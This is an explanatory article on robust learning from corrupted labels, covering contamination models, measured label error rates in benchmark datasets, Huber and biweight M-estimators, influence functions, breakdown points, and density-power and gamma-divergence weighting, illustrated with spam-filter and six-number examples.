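# Robust learning from corrupted labels: down-weighting outlying examples and tempering likelihoods

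## Corrupted labels and their effect on ordinary training

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that people have already labeled. A spam filter, for example, is trained on stored emails labeled "spam" or "legitimate" and then labels new emails as they arrive. Some of the stored labels are wrong because people click the wrong button, disagree about what spam is, or lie. Robust learning methods aim to fit a good model despite these errors, and many do so by limiting how much a badly fitting example can influence the fit.

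### Training as the minimising of an average loss

Write x for an email, y for its recorded label and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model does on one example. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the average over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the derivatives of L with respect to the parameters and takes a small step downhill. Since L is an average over n examples, each step is the average of the n steps that the examples would have produced individually. Examples with corrupted labels therefore get the same weight as the rest.

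Most classifiers output probabilities. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the recorded labels jointly most probable, so it maximises the product of the terms p(yᵢ | xᵢ). Taking the negative logarithm of this product gives a sum to minimise, so maximum likelihood is the special case in which the loss is −log p(y | x). In classification this loss is called cross-entropy. It is zero when the model gives the recorded label probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

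Wrong labels cause trouble in training because the cross-entropy gradient is larger when the model assigns the recorded label a lower probability. A classifier computes a score z_k for each class k and converts the scores to probabilities by p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j). The cross-entropy of an example with recorded label y is then −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(z_j). Its derivative is p_y − 1 with respect to the recorded label's score and p_k with respect to the score of every other class k. The gradient on the recorded label's score therefore has size 1 − p_y, which grows as p_y falls.

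If the filter gives an obvious piece of spam a spam probability of 0.99, the correct label produces a loss of 0.01 and a push of 0.01. If someone has filed the message as legitimate, the loss is 4.6 and the push is 0.99 in the wrong direction, so one wrong label cancels 99 correct ones on similar messages. In the simplest filters the spam score is a sum of word weights, so the push also changes the weight of every word in the message, and with it the score of all other mail that contains those words. The outsized effect of improbable labels also appears in the gradient of −log p, which is −1/p times the gradient of p. Much of robust estimation consists of altering the factor 1/p, which is 100 for a label with probability 0.01 and about 1 for a label with probability 0.99.

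A few wrong labels need not ruin the filter, though. Suppose 5% of some kind of spam is labelled "legitimate". The pushes balance when 0.95 × (1 − p) = 0.05 × p, that is, at p = 0.95. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training with cross-entropy reproduces the recorded label frequencies, including the errors, so the filter still blocks these messages, but with somewhat less confidence than it should. The harm is greater when most labels for some kind of message are wrong, or when the model is too rigid to treat the mislabelled kind separately and the errors affect how it classifies other mail. Very flexible models, by contrast, can memorise individual wrong labels.

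### Who chooses the bad examples

Statisticians and computer scientists use several contamination models, ranging roughly from mild to severe. The models differ mainly in who picks the bad examples and what that person knows. In each model, the contamination rate ε is the fraction of training examples that do not come from the distribution one wants to learn.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes label noise by the probability T_ij(x) that an example x of true class i carries the label j. With K classes, uniform noise means T_ii = 1 − ε and T_ij = ε/(K − 1) for each wrong class, whatever x contains. A faulty database that flips each label in a spam dataset with probability 5% would produce uniform noise without anyone choosing the wrong labels.

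Under class-dependent label noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on a message's true class but is the same for every message in that class. Most users delete spam without reporting it, so perhaps 30% of spam stays in the archive labeled as legitimate, while only 1% of legitimate mail is labeled as spam. By the balance above, the filter learns to give obvious spam a spam probability of 0.70, so it still classifies these messages as spam, but by a narrow margin.

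With input-dependent label noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the message itself, and the people who mislabel it have read it and mean no harm. Suppose newsletters are 3% of all mail, and users report 60% of them as spam despite having signed up for them. Only 1.8% of the labels in the archive are then wrong, but most newsletters are labeled "spam", so a filter that fits the data well will block them. Collecting more reports of the same kind increases the filter's confidence in the wrong label.

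Huber's contamination model, introduced by Peter Huber in 1964, allows whole examples to be corrupted, not only their labels. The data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of good examples and Q can be any distribution, including one that produces emails no honest person would write. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) assumes that ε is below one half, so that good examples form the majority. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines the model so that Q may depend on both P and the learning algorithm. The bad examples are still independent draws from Q, so they cannot be tailored to the particular emails in the archive.

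*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes how an attacker can defeat SpamBayes, a filter based on word frequencies, by sending spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. Training on those messages raises the spam score of legitimate mail. The attack works better with a sample of the victim's own mail, but a dictionary is enough. The attacker corrupts the text of the training messages, while their "spam" labels remain correct.

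The most severe model is adversarial replacement, also known as strong contamination. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) defines it as an adversary who inspects the whole sample, removes up to εn of the examples and replaces them with arbitrary ones. In *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023), the adversary also knows the true model and the algorithm. For example, with ε = 5%, an employee with write access to an archive of 1,000 emails could replace fifty of them. If the archive holds fifty phishing messages that imitate one particular bank, the employee can delete them all and insert fifty other emails. An adversary in Huber's model can only add points, according to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), and so could not remove those phishing messages.

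How much an adversary gains by seeing the sample before corrupting it depends on the task. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets out to prove that adversaries who see the sample are essentially no stronger than those who choose their corruptions beforehand when the task is to decide which of two distributions produced the sample. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* finds sharp separations between these two kinds of adversary when the task is to test a mean.

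The order from mild to severe is also only approximate. Huber's mixture keeps at least a share 1 − ε of every kind of good example. The newsletter errors violate this condition because they spoil 60% of one kind, although the overall error rate is 1.8%. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) likewise observes that, in regression, a model that lets the error rate vary with the input and bounds only its average is neither weaker nor stronger than Huber's.

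### How often real labels are wrong

Finding a wrong label requires a second judgment of the example, and published error rates depend heavily on who made that judgment and how many examples it covered.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a classifier to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example in eight of the datasets, and each of a random sample of flagged examples in the two largest. A label counted as wrong when fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples that the classifier did not flag.

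The flagging method estimated that 5.83% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set (50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes) are wrong, but human reviews of the full set found far more errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators review every image, with suggestions from several models, and found about 12% of the labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images show objects of more than one class and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the same labels with an older relabelling, in which raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, and found an error rate of 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. The validation set's error rate therefore remains uncertain by several percentage points even after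 two full human reviews, and neither figure describes the much larger training set.

Text datasets are labelled no more accurately. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Four language models relabelled the examples, and two experts decided every case in which the models' combined label differed from the original. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels in each dataset were wrong. These estimates are imprecise because the samples are small. For the dataset with the highest error rate, the 95% confidence interval for the full dataset starts at 15.8%.

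Wei and colleagues asked how good the labels are that anonymous paid workers produce in the first place. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with three workers for each image. "Wrong" here means different from the official label. That is a fair standard for CIFAR-10, because in Guo's count only 0.8% of the official test labels differ from the most common of about fifty human votes. The researchers then trained the same network with plain cross-entropy on each set of labels. They repeated the training with simulated class-dependent noise that had the same class-to-class error rates as the workers' labels. (The last column below adds the gap they report to the accuracy in the column before it.)

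| CIFAR-10 training labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0 by definition | 92.9% | – |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.03% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker | 17.2–18.1% | 85.0–86.5% | about 91% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.21% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The last row is a stress test that the researchers constructed, and no real annotator made that many errors. The comparison between the two accuracy columns matters more. Simulated errors at a rate of 9% lower accuracy by less than one point, while human errors at the same rate lower it by five. Human mistakes are concentrated on particular images. To test this, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters by appearance and compared the workers' error patterns in each cluster with the simulated ones. They rejected the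 hypothesis that the errors are independent of the image, with a p-value of around 10⁻³⁶. Simulated flips are therefore an easier test of a method than human errors, at least on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and one worker labeled each image. 40.20% of the workers' labels differed from the official ones, and training on them reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 55.5%. Accuracy differed by only 1.2 points between human and simulated errors. Some of the differing labels were still reasonable descriptions of the image. For example, workers tended to write "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, which is officially labeled "flatfish".

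The rate of label errors also leaves out their direction. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied wildlife records from Kenya that determine conservation payments. The submitted species labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after expert review. Recording a cow as a lion adds a rare species that was never there, while confusing two common, closely related animals barely changes the score.

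### Disagreement as evidence

A robust loss uses no outside information about any single email. It relies on the inference that if a model that fits most of the data gives a recorded label very low probability, the label is probably wrong and its example should count for less. How well this works depends less on how many examples are bad than on where they lie. Fujisawa and colleagues stress that estimation can stay accurate at a fixed, substantial contamination rate ε as long as the bad examples lie mostly where the model of the good data has low density.

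This inference can be tested wherever people have rechecked the labels. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and found 1,892 images for which none of them predicted the recorded label. Of those with a clear human verdict, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of all images. Ranking the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the recorded label, which is closer to what a loss function measures, did nearly as well, with 58% wrong among the same number of lowest-ranked images. Nahum and colleagues found that when their language models were over 95% confident in a different label, the recorded label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. In the ten datasets of Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors, but the share varied widely, with 15 of 100 confirmed in MNIST and 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a collection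 of sound clips.

Disagreement is therefore good evidence that a label is wrong, but not proof. Even when 66 classifiers are unanimous, about four in ten of the labels they contradict are correct, so a method that ignored those images would lose sound data, much of it unusual. Finding wrong labels is also harder in actual training than in the ImageNet test, because those classifiers had learned from other images, whereas a robust loss evaluates each example using a model that is being fitted to that same example. In the newsletter case, the filter learns the majority error, so the examples that look suspicious are the four in ten newsletters with the correct label.

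Another remedy is to clean the data, which changes the records themselves, whereas a robust loss changes only their weight in the fit. An expert who rereads an email brings in knowledge that the model lacks, but expert review takes a lot of work. Lin and colleagues needed a median of 603 expert reviews to estimate the error rate of 33,403 wildlife labels to within two percentage points, using a method designed to save reviews; an earlier method needed 4,021. Automatic cleaning takes less human effort and is more like a robust loss, because it also relies on a fitted model. The audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) recovers between 54% and 96% of the true error rate, and at least 93% of the examples it counts have wrong labels. In *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), a repair tool corrects 90% of the bad labels it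 detects in a set of news articles with 40% input-dependent noise, a type the paper describes as harder to detect and repair. Both tools at least produce a list of suspect examples that a person can check.

A robust loss also doesn't protect against inputs altered after training. A spammer who writes "fr3e m0ney" to evade a trained filter hasn't changed its training data, and the labels in that data may all have been correct. Goldblum and colleagues classify such evasion attacks separately from attacks that poison training data, although backdoor attacks involve both training and deployment because they plant a trigger in the training set for later use.

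## How far one example can move an estimate

The theory behind robust losses grew out of the problem of finding the centre of a list of numbers when some of them are wrong. For example, six measurements of one quantity might be 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 50, where the 50 is a typing error. Their mean is 16.67, which is far from all six. Their median, halfway between the two middle values, is 10.05. If the typist had entered 5,000 instead, the mean would be 841.67 and the median would still be 10.05.

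### M-estimators

The residual e = x − θ is the gap between a recorded value x and the estimate θ. The mean minimises the sum of e²/2 over the data, and the median minimises the sum of |e|. Huber studied estimates between these two in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992). An M-estimator is the θ that minimises Σρ(xᵢ − θ) for a chosen loss ρ, or that solves Σψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0, where ψ is the derivative of ρ. The M stands for "maximum likelihood type", because setting ρ = −log p gives maximum likelihood. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) credits Huber's paper with the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to hold approximately.

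The derivative ψ(e) is the push that an example with residual e exerts on the estimate. Under squared error the push equals the residual, so the 50 pushes in proportion to its distance. Under absolute error every example above the estimate pushes with force 1, and the 50 has no more say than the 10.1. Huber's loss behaves like squared error up to a threshold k and like absolute error beyond it. The biweight (or bisquare) of the American statistician John Tukey goes further and ignores examples beyond its threshold altogether. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, set out the formulas, in which abs(e) is the size of the residual:

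| Loss | Range of e | ρ(e) | ψ(e) | Weight ψ(e)/e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | all | e²/2 | e | 1 |
| Huber | −k to k | e²/2 | e | 1 |
| Huber | farther out | k·abs(e) − k²/2 | k with the sign of e | k/abs(e) |
| Biweight | −k to k | (k²/6)(1 − (1 − (e/k)²)³) | e(1 − (e/k)²)² | (1 − (e/k)²)² |
| Biweight | farther out | k²/6 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the example weight, the factor by which the method multiplies an example's ordinary push.

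Suppose the measurements have a known standard deviation of 1, and Huber's loss uses k = 1.345. The residuals of the five good values are within this threshold, so they enter the estimating equation unchanged, while the bad value of 50 contributes only 1.345. The good values sum to 50, so the estimate θ solves 50 − 5θ + 1.345 = 0, which gives θ = 10.27. The bad value has a weight of 0.034. Replacing it with 5,000 lowers its weight but leaves the estimate at 10.27.

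With k = 4.685, a biweight estimate near 10 gives the value 50 zero weight and settles at 10.0, the mean of the good values. Statisticians call such a method redescending, because an example's influence on the estimate first rises and then falls back to zero as the example becomes more extreme. Minimising a density power divergence, which weights each example by a power of the probability the model assigns it, is also redescending.

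The biweight has an advantage over Huber's loss only for gross errors, and a plausible wrong value does about as much harm under either. The biweight's push peaks at 1.34, almost exactly Huber's cap, when the residual is k/√5, about 2.1. If the mistyped value had been 13 instead of 50, the biweight estimate would be 10.24 and Huber's would again be 10.27.

### Computing the estimate by reweighting

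Squared error has a closed-form solution, and most robust losses do not. The usual algorithm, iteratively reweighted least squares, turns the robust problem into a series of ordinary ones. Since ψ(e) equals the weight times e, the equation Σψ(eᵢ) = 0 is the same as Σwᵢeᵢ = 0, the condition for a weighted mean. The weights depend on the residuals, though, and the residuals depend on the estimate, so the algorithm has to go round in a loop:

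1. Choose a starting estimate, such as the mean.
2. Compute each residual and, from it, each weight.
3. Compute the weighted mean (in regression, the weighted least-squares fit) with those weights held fixed.
4. Return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

To fit the six numbers with Huber's loss, we start from their mean, 16.67. The good values are about 6.7 away from it and get weights of about 0.20, while the 50 is 33.3 away and gets 0.04. The weighted mean is 11.54. The next two rounds give 10.33 and 10.27, and the estimate stays there.

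The same start fails for the biweight. All six values lie more than 4.685 from 16.67, so every weight is zero and the weighted mean is undefined. A start at the median leads to 10.0, but a start at 50 stays there, because the bad value has zero residual and the five good ones get zero weight. The total loss is 18.3 at 50 and 3.7 at 10, but a method that moves downhill in small steps can't cross the flat region between them.

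Huber's loss is convex, so in the location problem the sum of the losses has no local minimum above the lowest one. Any loss that levels off for large residuals is not convex and lacks this guarantee, so a redescending method needs a robust starting estimate.

### Measuring the spread

The earlier estimates assumed a standard deviation of 1. In practice the threshold is a multiple of an estimated standard deviation σ, and the usual estimate of σ is even more sensitive to outliers than the mean. For the six numbers it is 16.33, which raises Huber's threshold to 21.96 and moves his estimate to 14.39. The biweight does no better, at 14.4, because the bad value now falls well inside its threshold.

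Fox and Weisberg describe the common remedy, which estimates σ by dividing the median absolute residual by 0.6745, because half of normally distributed values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre. The six absolute residuals, measured from the median, have a median of 0.15, so σ is about 0.22 and Huber's estimate is 10.06.

Deleting outliers first also fails here, because the 50 inflates the standard deviation. A rule that discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean would keep the 50, which is only 2.04 away. No value in a sample of six can be farther out than that, because moving it away from the others also increases the standard deviation. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, adds that several outliers can mask one another, so that a cleaning rule rejects none of them.

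One could also estimate θ and σ together by minimising a single objective. Loh notes that this objective is generally not convex, even when ρ is. Huber found a convex version, but it requires a constant that depends on the exact error distribution, which an analyst rarely knows. The convex version also rules out redescending losses. Loh considers the theory for unknown scale far from complete.

### The price on clean data

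When the data are clean and normal, the mean has the smallest variance available in large samples, and any robust estimate does worse. Its efficiency is the mean's variance divided by its own. An estimate with 95% efficiency needs about 1,000 clean examples to be as precise as the mean of 950. For a standard normal distribution Φ, *Robust Regression with Density Power Divergence* gives the formula

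efficiency = (∫ψ′ dΦ)² / ∫ψ² dΦ

The usual thresholds, k = 1.345σ for Huber's loss and k = 4.685σ for the biweight, are chosen to give 95% of the mean's efficiency on normally distributed data. The median reaches only 64%. Lower thresholds resist outliers better but use clean data less efficiently. *The ROBUSTREG Procedure*, from the manual for the widely used statistics program SAS, lists default thresholds, most of them set by the same 95% rule, and states that estimates usually depend more on the threshold than on the choice of weight function.

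Huber had a different way to choose k. He asked which M-estimator has the smallest worst-case variance when a share ε of otherwise normal data comes from any symmetric contaminating distribution. The answer is Huber's loss, with k given by

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ is the normal density. The solution is about 1.95 for ε = 1% and 1.14 for ε = 10%, and the conventional 1.345 is optimal for a contamination rate of about 5.8%. As ε approaches zero the estimate becomes the mean, and as ε grows it approaches the median. The symmetry assumption is generous. Errors that fall equally on both sides widen the spread of the estimate without shifting its centre, whereas wrong labels often lean one way, like the spam that users delete without reporting.

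### Vanishing contamination and the influence function

Frank Hampel developed a second approach in his 1968 thesis. He treated an estimate as a function T of the whole data distribution F and asked for its derivative. The influence function at a point x is

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

where Δₓ is a distribution with all its mass at x. It gives the rate at which the estimate moves when a vanishingly small share of contamination appears at x. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used this derivative to compare trimmed means, Huber's estimates and other M-estimators.

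For the mean, IF(x) is x minus the mean, which is unbounded. For an M-estimator it is ψ(x − T) divided by the average of ψ′ over F, so a bounded ψ gives a bounded influence function. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) uses the usual term for an estimate with this property, B-robust, where B stands for bias. On standard normal data the largest possible influence is 1.25 for the median and 1.64 for Huber's estimate at k = 1.345. Hampel's approach also leads to Huber's loss, because Huber's estimator has the smallest variance among M-estimators of a normal centre whose influence stays under a given cap. The argument does not assume symmetric contamination.

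A derivative describes small changes, but the bad value in the six-number example makes up a sixth of the data. Multiplying that share by Huber's influence of 1.345 on these five good values gives a predicted shift of 0.22, while the actual shift is 0.27.

### A fixed fraction and the breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Loh defines it as the largest fraction that cannot, which differs by one example. A single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to zero as the sample grows. Two bad values cannot do this to the median of six numbers, but three can. The median of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 50, 50 and 50 is 30, and it grows without limit as the three bad values increase. Huber's loss on the same six values is minimized by every θ from about 11.3 to 48.7.

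An estimate of a centre should move by c when c is added to every value. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* cites a 1983 result of Donoho and Huber that no estimate with this property has a breakdown point above 1/2. The reason is that when half the values are corrupted, as in the three-against-three sample, we cannot tell from the values which half is bad.

Breakdown is a crude standard, since an estimate can be badly wrong long before it is arbitrarily wrong. Huber's contamination model gives a finer one. Suppose the good data are normal with standard deviation 1 and centre 0, and a share ε comes from anywhere. The contamination does most damage to the median when all of it lies on one side. The median then sits at the point b where the good data to its left make up half of everything, (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2. The worst bias is therefore

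b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

standard deviations. The table compares it with the shift that the influence function predicts, 1.25 times ε.

| Contamination rate ε | Worst bias of the median | Influence-function prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 0.61 |

Loh reproduces a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues: the prediction tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 12.5% and 25%. At 25% the prediction is more than a quarter too low, so it is usable only if an error that large is acceptable. A bounded influence function doesn't imply a high breakdown point, or the reverse. A method with a bounded influence function is therefore not guaranteed to tolerate a dataset in which 40% of the labels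 are wrong.

More data will not remove the bias of 0.14 at 10% contamination, and no estimate that shifts with the data has a smaller worst-case bias. The argument uses two normal curves whose centres are 2b apart, where b is the bias. Taking the higher curve at each point and multiplying by 1 − ε, where ε is the contaminated fraction, gives a proper distribution. It could be the left-hand normal with contamination on the right, or the right-hand normal with contamination on the left. Any estimate gives the same answer in both cases, so it is off by b or more in at least one of them.

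Bad examples can move an estimate further when there are many parameters, even if the breakdown point stays the same. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses the componentwise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, to show why the breakdown point is not enough. This median has a high breakdown point, but at ε = 0.1 a cluster of bad points that is extreme in every coordinate shifts each coordinate of the estimate by 0.14. In 100 dimensions, those shifts combine to a distance of 1.4. Tukey's multivariate median avoids this growth, though Loh notes that it is very slow to compute in high dimensions.

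In regression, too few examples per parameter can lower the breakdown point. Donoho and Montanari (2015) found in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* that, with two examples per parameter, the variance of the best-tuned Huber estimate grows without bound as contamination approaches 19%.

### Extreme inputs

The examples so far were numbers without inputs. Regression predicts y from inputs x, and SAS dates the use of M-estimation in regression to Huber's work of 1973. The equation to solve becomes Σψ(yᵢ − xᵢθ)xᵢ = 0, so each example contributes ψ of its residual multiplied by its input. Loh accordingly splits the influence function into one factor for the residual and another for the position of the input. A bounded ψ limits only the first factor. Statisticians call examples with extreme inputs leverage points, by analogy with a long lever multiplying a small force.

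To put the six numbers into a regression, let the five good values be the recorded totals of orders for a single item, and let θ be the price per item. The sixth order was for 100 items, and someone recorded its total as 50 instead of about 1,000. The price should be about 10, but least squares gives 0.505 and Huber's loss does no better, at 0.501. Under Huber's loss, the five good orders can push θ upwards with a force of at most 1.345 each, or 6.7 together, while the bad order can push it downwards with a force of up to 134.5, so the fit has to pass almost exactly through the bad order.

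If the biweight started at the right price, 10.0, it would stay there, because the bad order's residual would be −950, large enough for that order to get zero weight. If it starts from the least-squares fit, it discards the five good orders instead and stops at 0.50.

A spam filter that adds up word weights has the same weakness. Cross-entropy already caps the gradient for a class score at 1 in magnitude, much as Huber's loss would, but the gradient for a word's weight is that number times the word's count in the message. A mislabeled email that contains a word a hundred times can produce a gradient for that word's weight a hundred times as large as an email that contains it once. Limiting how improbable a label can be under the model does not limit the effect of the word count.

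### Bounded-influence and high-breakdown regression

One remedy is to cap the whole product ψ(r)x, where r is the residual and x is the input. The Hampel–Krasker estimator, which Loh describes, replaces this product with ψ(r‖Ax‖)x/‖Ax‖, where A is a matrix that puts the inputs on a common scale. With Huber's ψ and threshold k, an example keeps its full weight only if its residual is below k/‖Ax‖, so an example with a more distant input must fit more closely to keep it. In the order data, with A set to 1 for simplicity, this reduces the bad order's push from 134.5 to 1.345 and gives an estimated price of 9.73.

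High-breakdown methods are designed to tolerate larger fractions of corrupted examples. Least trimmed squares, for example, fits only the examples with the smallest squared residuals, typically a little more than half of the data. Fox and Weisberg describe the MM-estimator, which takes its starting point and its estimate of σ from a high-breakdown fit, then runs an M-estimator, often the biweight. This keeps the high breakdown point, recovers most of the efficiency that trimming loses, and gives the biweight the good starting point it needs.

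Fox and Weisberg ran these methods on the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan's data, which relate the prestige of 45 occupations to income and education. The least-squares coefficient on income is 0.60, but it rises to 0.87 when they leave out two occupations, ministers and railroad conductors. Huber's loss gives 0.70, the biweight with an MM start 0.78 and least trimmed squares 0.81. Methods that limit the influence of outliers more strongly come closer to the result of deleting the two occupations. But nothing suggests that the ministers' record is a mistake, since an occupation can be respected and badly paid. Whether 0.87 is a better estimate than 0.60 depends on whether the goal is a rule for most occupations or for all of them.

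Fox and Weisberg also simulated 100 good points along a rising line and added a tight cluster of bad points below it. Median regression, which minimises absolute residuals, stayed close to the good line with 20 or 30 bad points. With 75, or 43% of the data, it did no better than least squares, though they note that the distinction between good and bad data is hard to justify at that point. They also advise against very-high-breakdown estimates unless the analyst trusts the model, because the analyst cannot use such a fit to diagnose a wrong model. If a straight line is fitted to the best-behaved half of a curved dataset, it will look fine and the rest of the curve will look like outliers.

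## Weighting examples by the model's own probability

Density-power methods weight each example by a power of the model's probability for its label, or of the model's density if the example is a recorded number. They therefore work for both labels and numbers, whereas Huber's loss and the biweight need a residual, which a label such as "spam" does not have.

### From likelihood to the density power divergence

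Let g be the distribution that produced the data and f the model's distribution with parameters θ. For labels, read probabilities for densities and sums for integrals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

∫ g log(g/f) = ∫ g log g − ∫ g log f

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Only the last integral depends on θ. This integral is an average over the distribution of the data, so the sample average of log f(xᵢ) estimates it. Minimising the divergence therefore amounts to maximising the likelihood. The weakness of this approach is that log f(xᵢ) falls without limit as f(xᵢ) approaches zero.

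Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, replaced the logarithm with a power. For β > 0 their divergence is

d(g, f) = ∫ [f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) g f^β + (1/β) g^(1+β)]

This too is zero only when the distributions agree. It turns into the Kullback–Leibler divergence as β approaches zero, and at β = 1 it is the squared distance ∫(f − g)². The last term does not involve θ, and the middle one is again an average over the data, so the loss for a single example is

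ℓ(θ; xᵢ) = ∫ f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) f(xᵢ)^β

If the model makes an example ever less probable, the second term shrinks to zero and the loss levels off.

### The weight and the correction

Write u for the derivative of log f with respect to θ, which is the ordinary maximum-likelihood push. The derivative of f^β is β f^β u, so setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)^β u(xᵢ) = ∫ f^(1+β) u

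The left-hand side weights each example's gradient by f(xᵢ)^β. If p is the probability the model gives the label, the factor 1/p in the cross-entropy gradient becomes p^(β−1). With β = 0.5, a label with probability 0.01 gets a factor of 10 instead of 100, and with β = 1 the factor is 1 for every label.

The right-hand side corrects for the bias that the weights introduce. On clean data from the model, the pushes u average to zero, but the weighted pushes generally do not, because the weights favour typical examples. The average of the weighted pushes on clean data is ∫ f^(1+β) u, so subtracting it makes the equation hold at the true parameters. Without this correction, an estimate of a normal distribution's variance would converge to 1 − β times the true variance, or half of it at β = 0.5, because the weights reduce the contribution of the tails.

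An estimate is Fisher-consistent if it gives the right answer on unlimited clean data. Kalogridis, Claeskens and Van Aelst (2023), in *Robust and efficient estimation of nonparametric generalized linear models*, point out that earlier robust methods for the curve-fitting models they study need ad hoc corrections to be Fisher-consistent, whereas the divergence already includes the correction. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss for deep classifiers, uses the same weight without the correction.

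### The normal mean and the choice of β

The correction is zero for the mean of a normal distribution. Ghosh and Basu (2014) note in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* that this happens whenever ∫ f^(1+β) does not depend on the location parameter. A normal distribution meets this condition because shifting its curve leaves the integral unchanged. An example e standard deviations from the estimate has weight exp(−βe²/2), apart from a constant that cancels. Putting ψ(e) = e·exp(−βe²/2) into the efficiency formula for M-estimators gives an efficiency of (1 + 2β)^(3/2) / (1 + β)³.

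| β | Weight at 1 standard deviation | Weight at 2 | Weight at 4 | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 83.8% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.0003 | 65.0% |

At β = 1, the estimate is barely more efficient than the median. The conventional target of 95% efficiency corresponds to a β of about 0.22, at which an example four standard deviations from the mean still keeps a sixth of its ordinary weight.

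No value of β suits every dataset, because the best one depends on how much contamination there is and where it lies. One approach sets β by how much efficiency the analyst is willing to give up on clean data. Another picks the β with the smallest estimated mean squared error. It measures bias as the distance from a preliminary robust fit, so the result depends on that fit. Kalogridis and colleagues choose β from the data, usually between 0 and 1, and prove that their estimate still converges when β is chosen this way. Fujisawa and colleagues fix the power at 0.5 or 1 in their main experiments and list how to choose it from the data as an open question.

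### Normalised weights: the γ-divergence

Suppose a fraction ε of the data is so improbable under the model that it gets no weight. The left-hand side of the estimating equation still divides by all n examples, so it falls to 1 − ε times its clean value, while the correction on the right is unchanged. This mismatch does not affect the estimated mean of a normal distribution, where the correction is zero, but it biases the estimated standard deviation. With β = 0.5 and the mean known, the estimated standard deviation is 9% too large when 20% of the data are infinitely far away, and 26% too large when 40% are.

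The γ-divergence, which Hironori Fujisawa and Shinto Eguchi introduced in 2008, removes the mismatch. In the notation of Kawashima and Fujisawa (2018), in *On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression*, one minimises

−(1/γ) log ∫ g f^γ + (1/(1+γ)) log ∫ f^(1+γ)

where γ plays the part of β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ f(xᵢ)^γ u(xᵢ) / Σ f(xᵢ)^γ = ∫ f^(1+γ) u / ∫ f^(1+γ)

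The weights on the left now sum to one, so examples with zero weight are also excluded from the count. In the example above, the estimated standard deviation is correct at both 20% and 40%.

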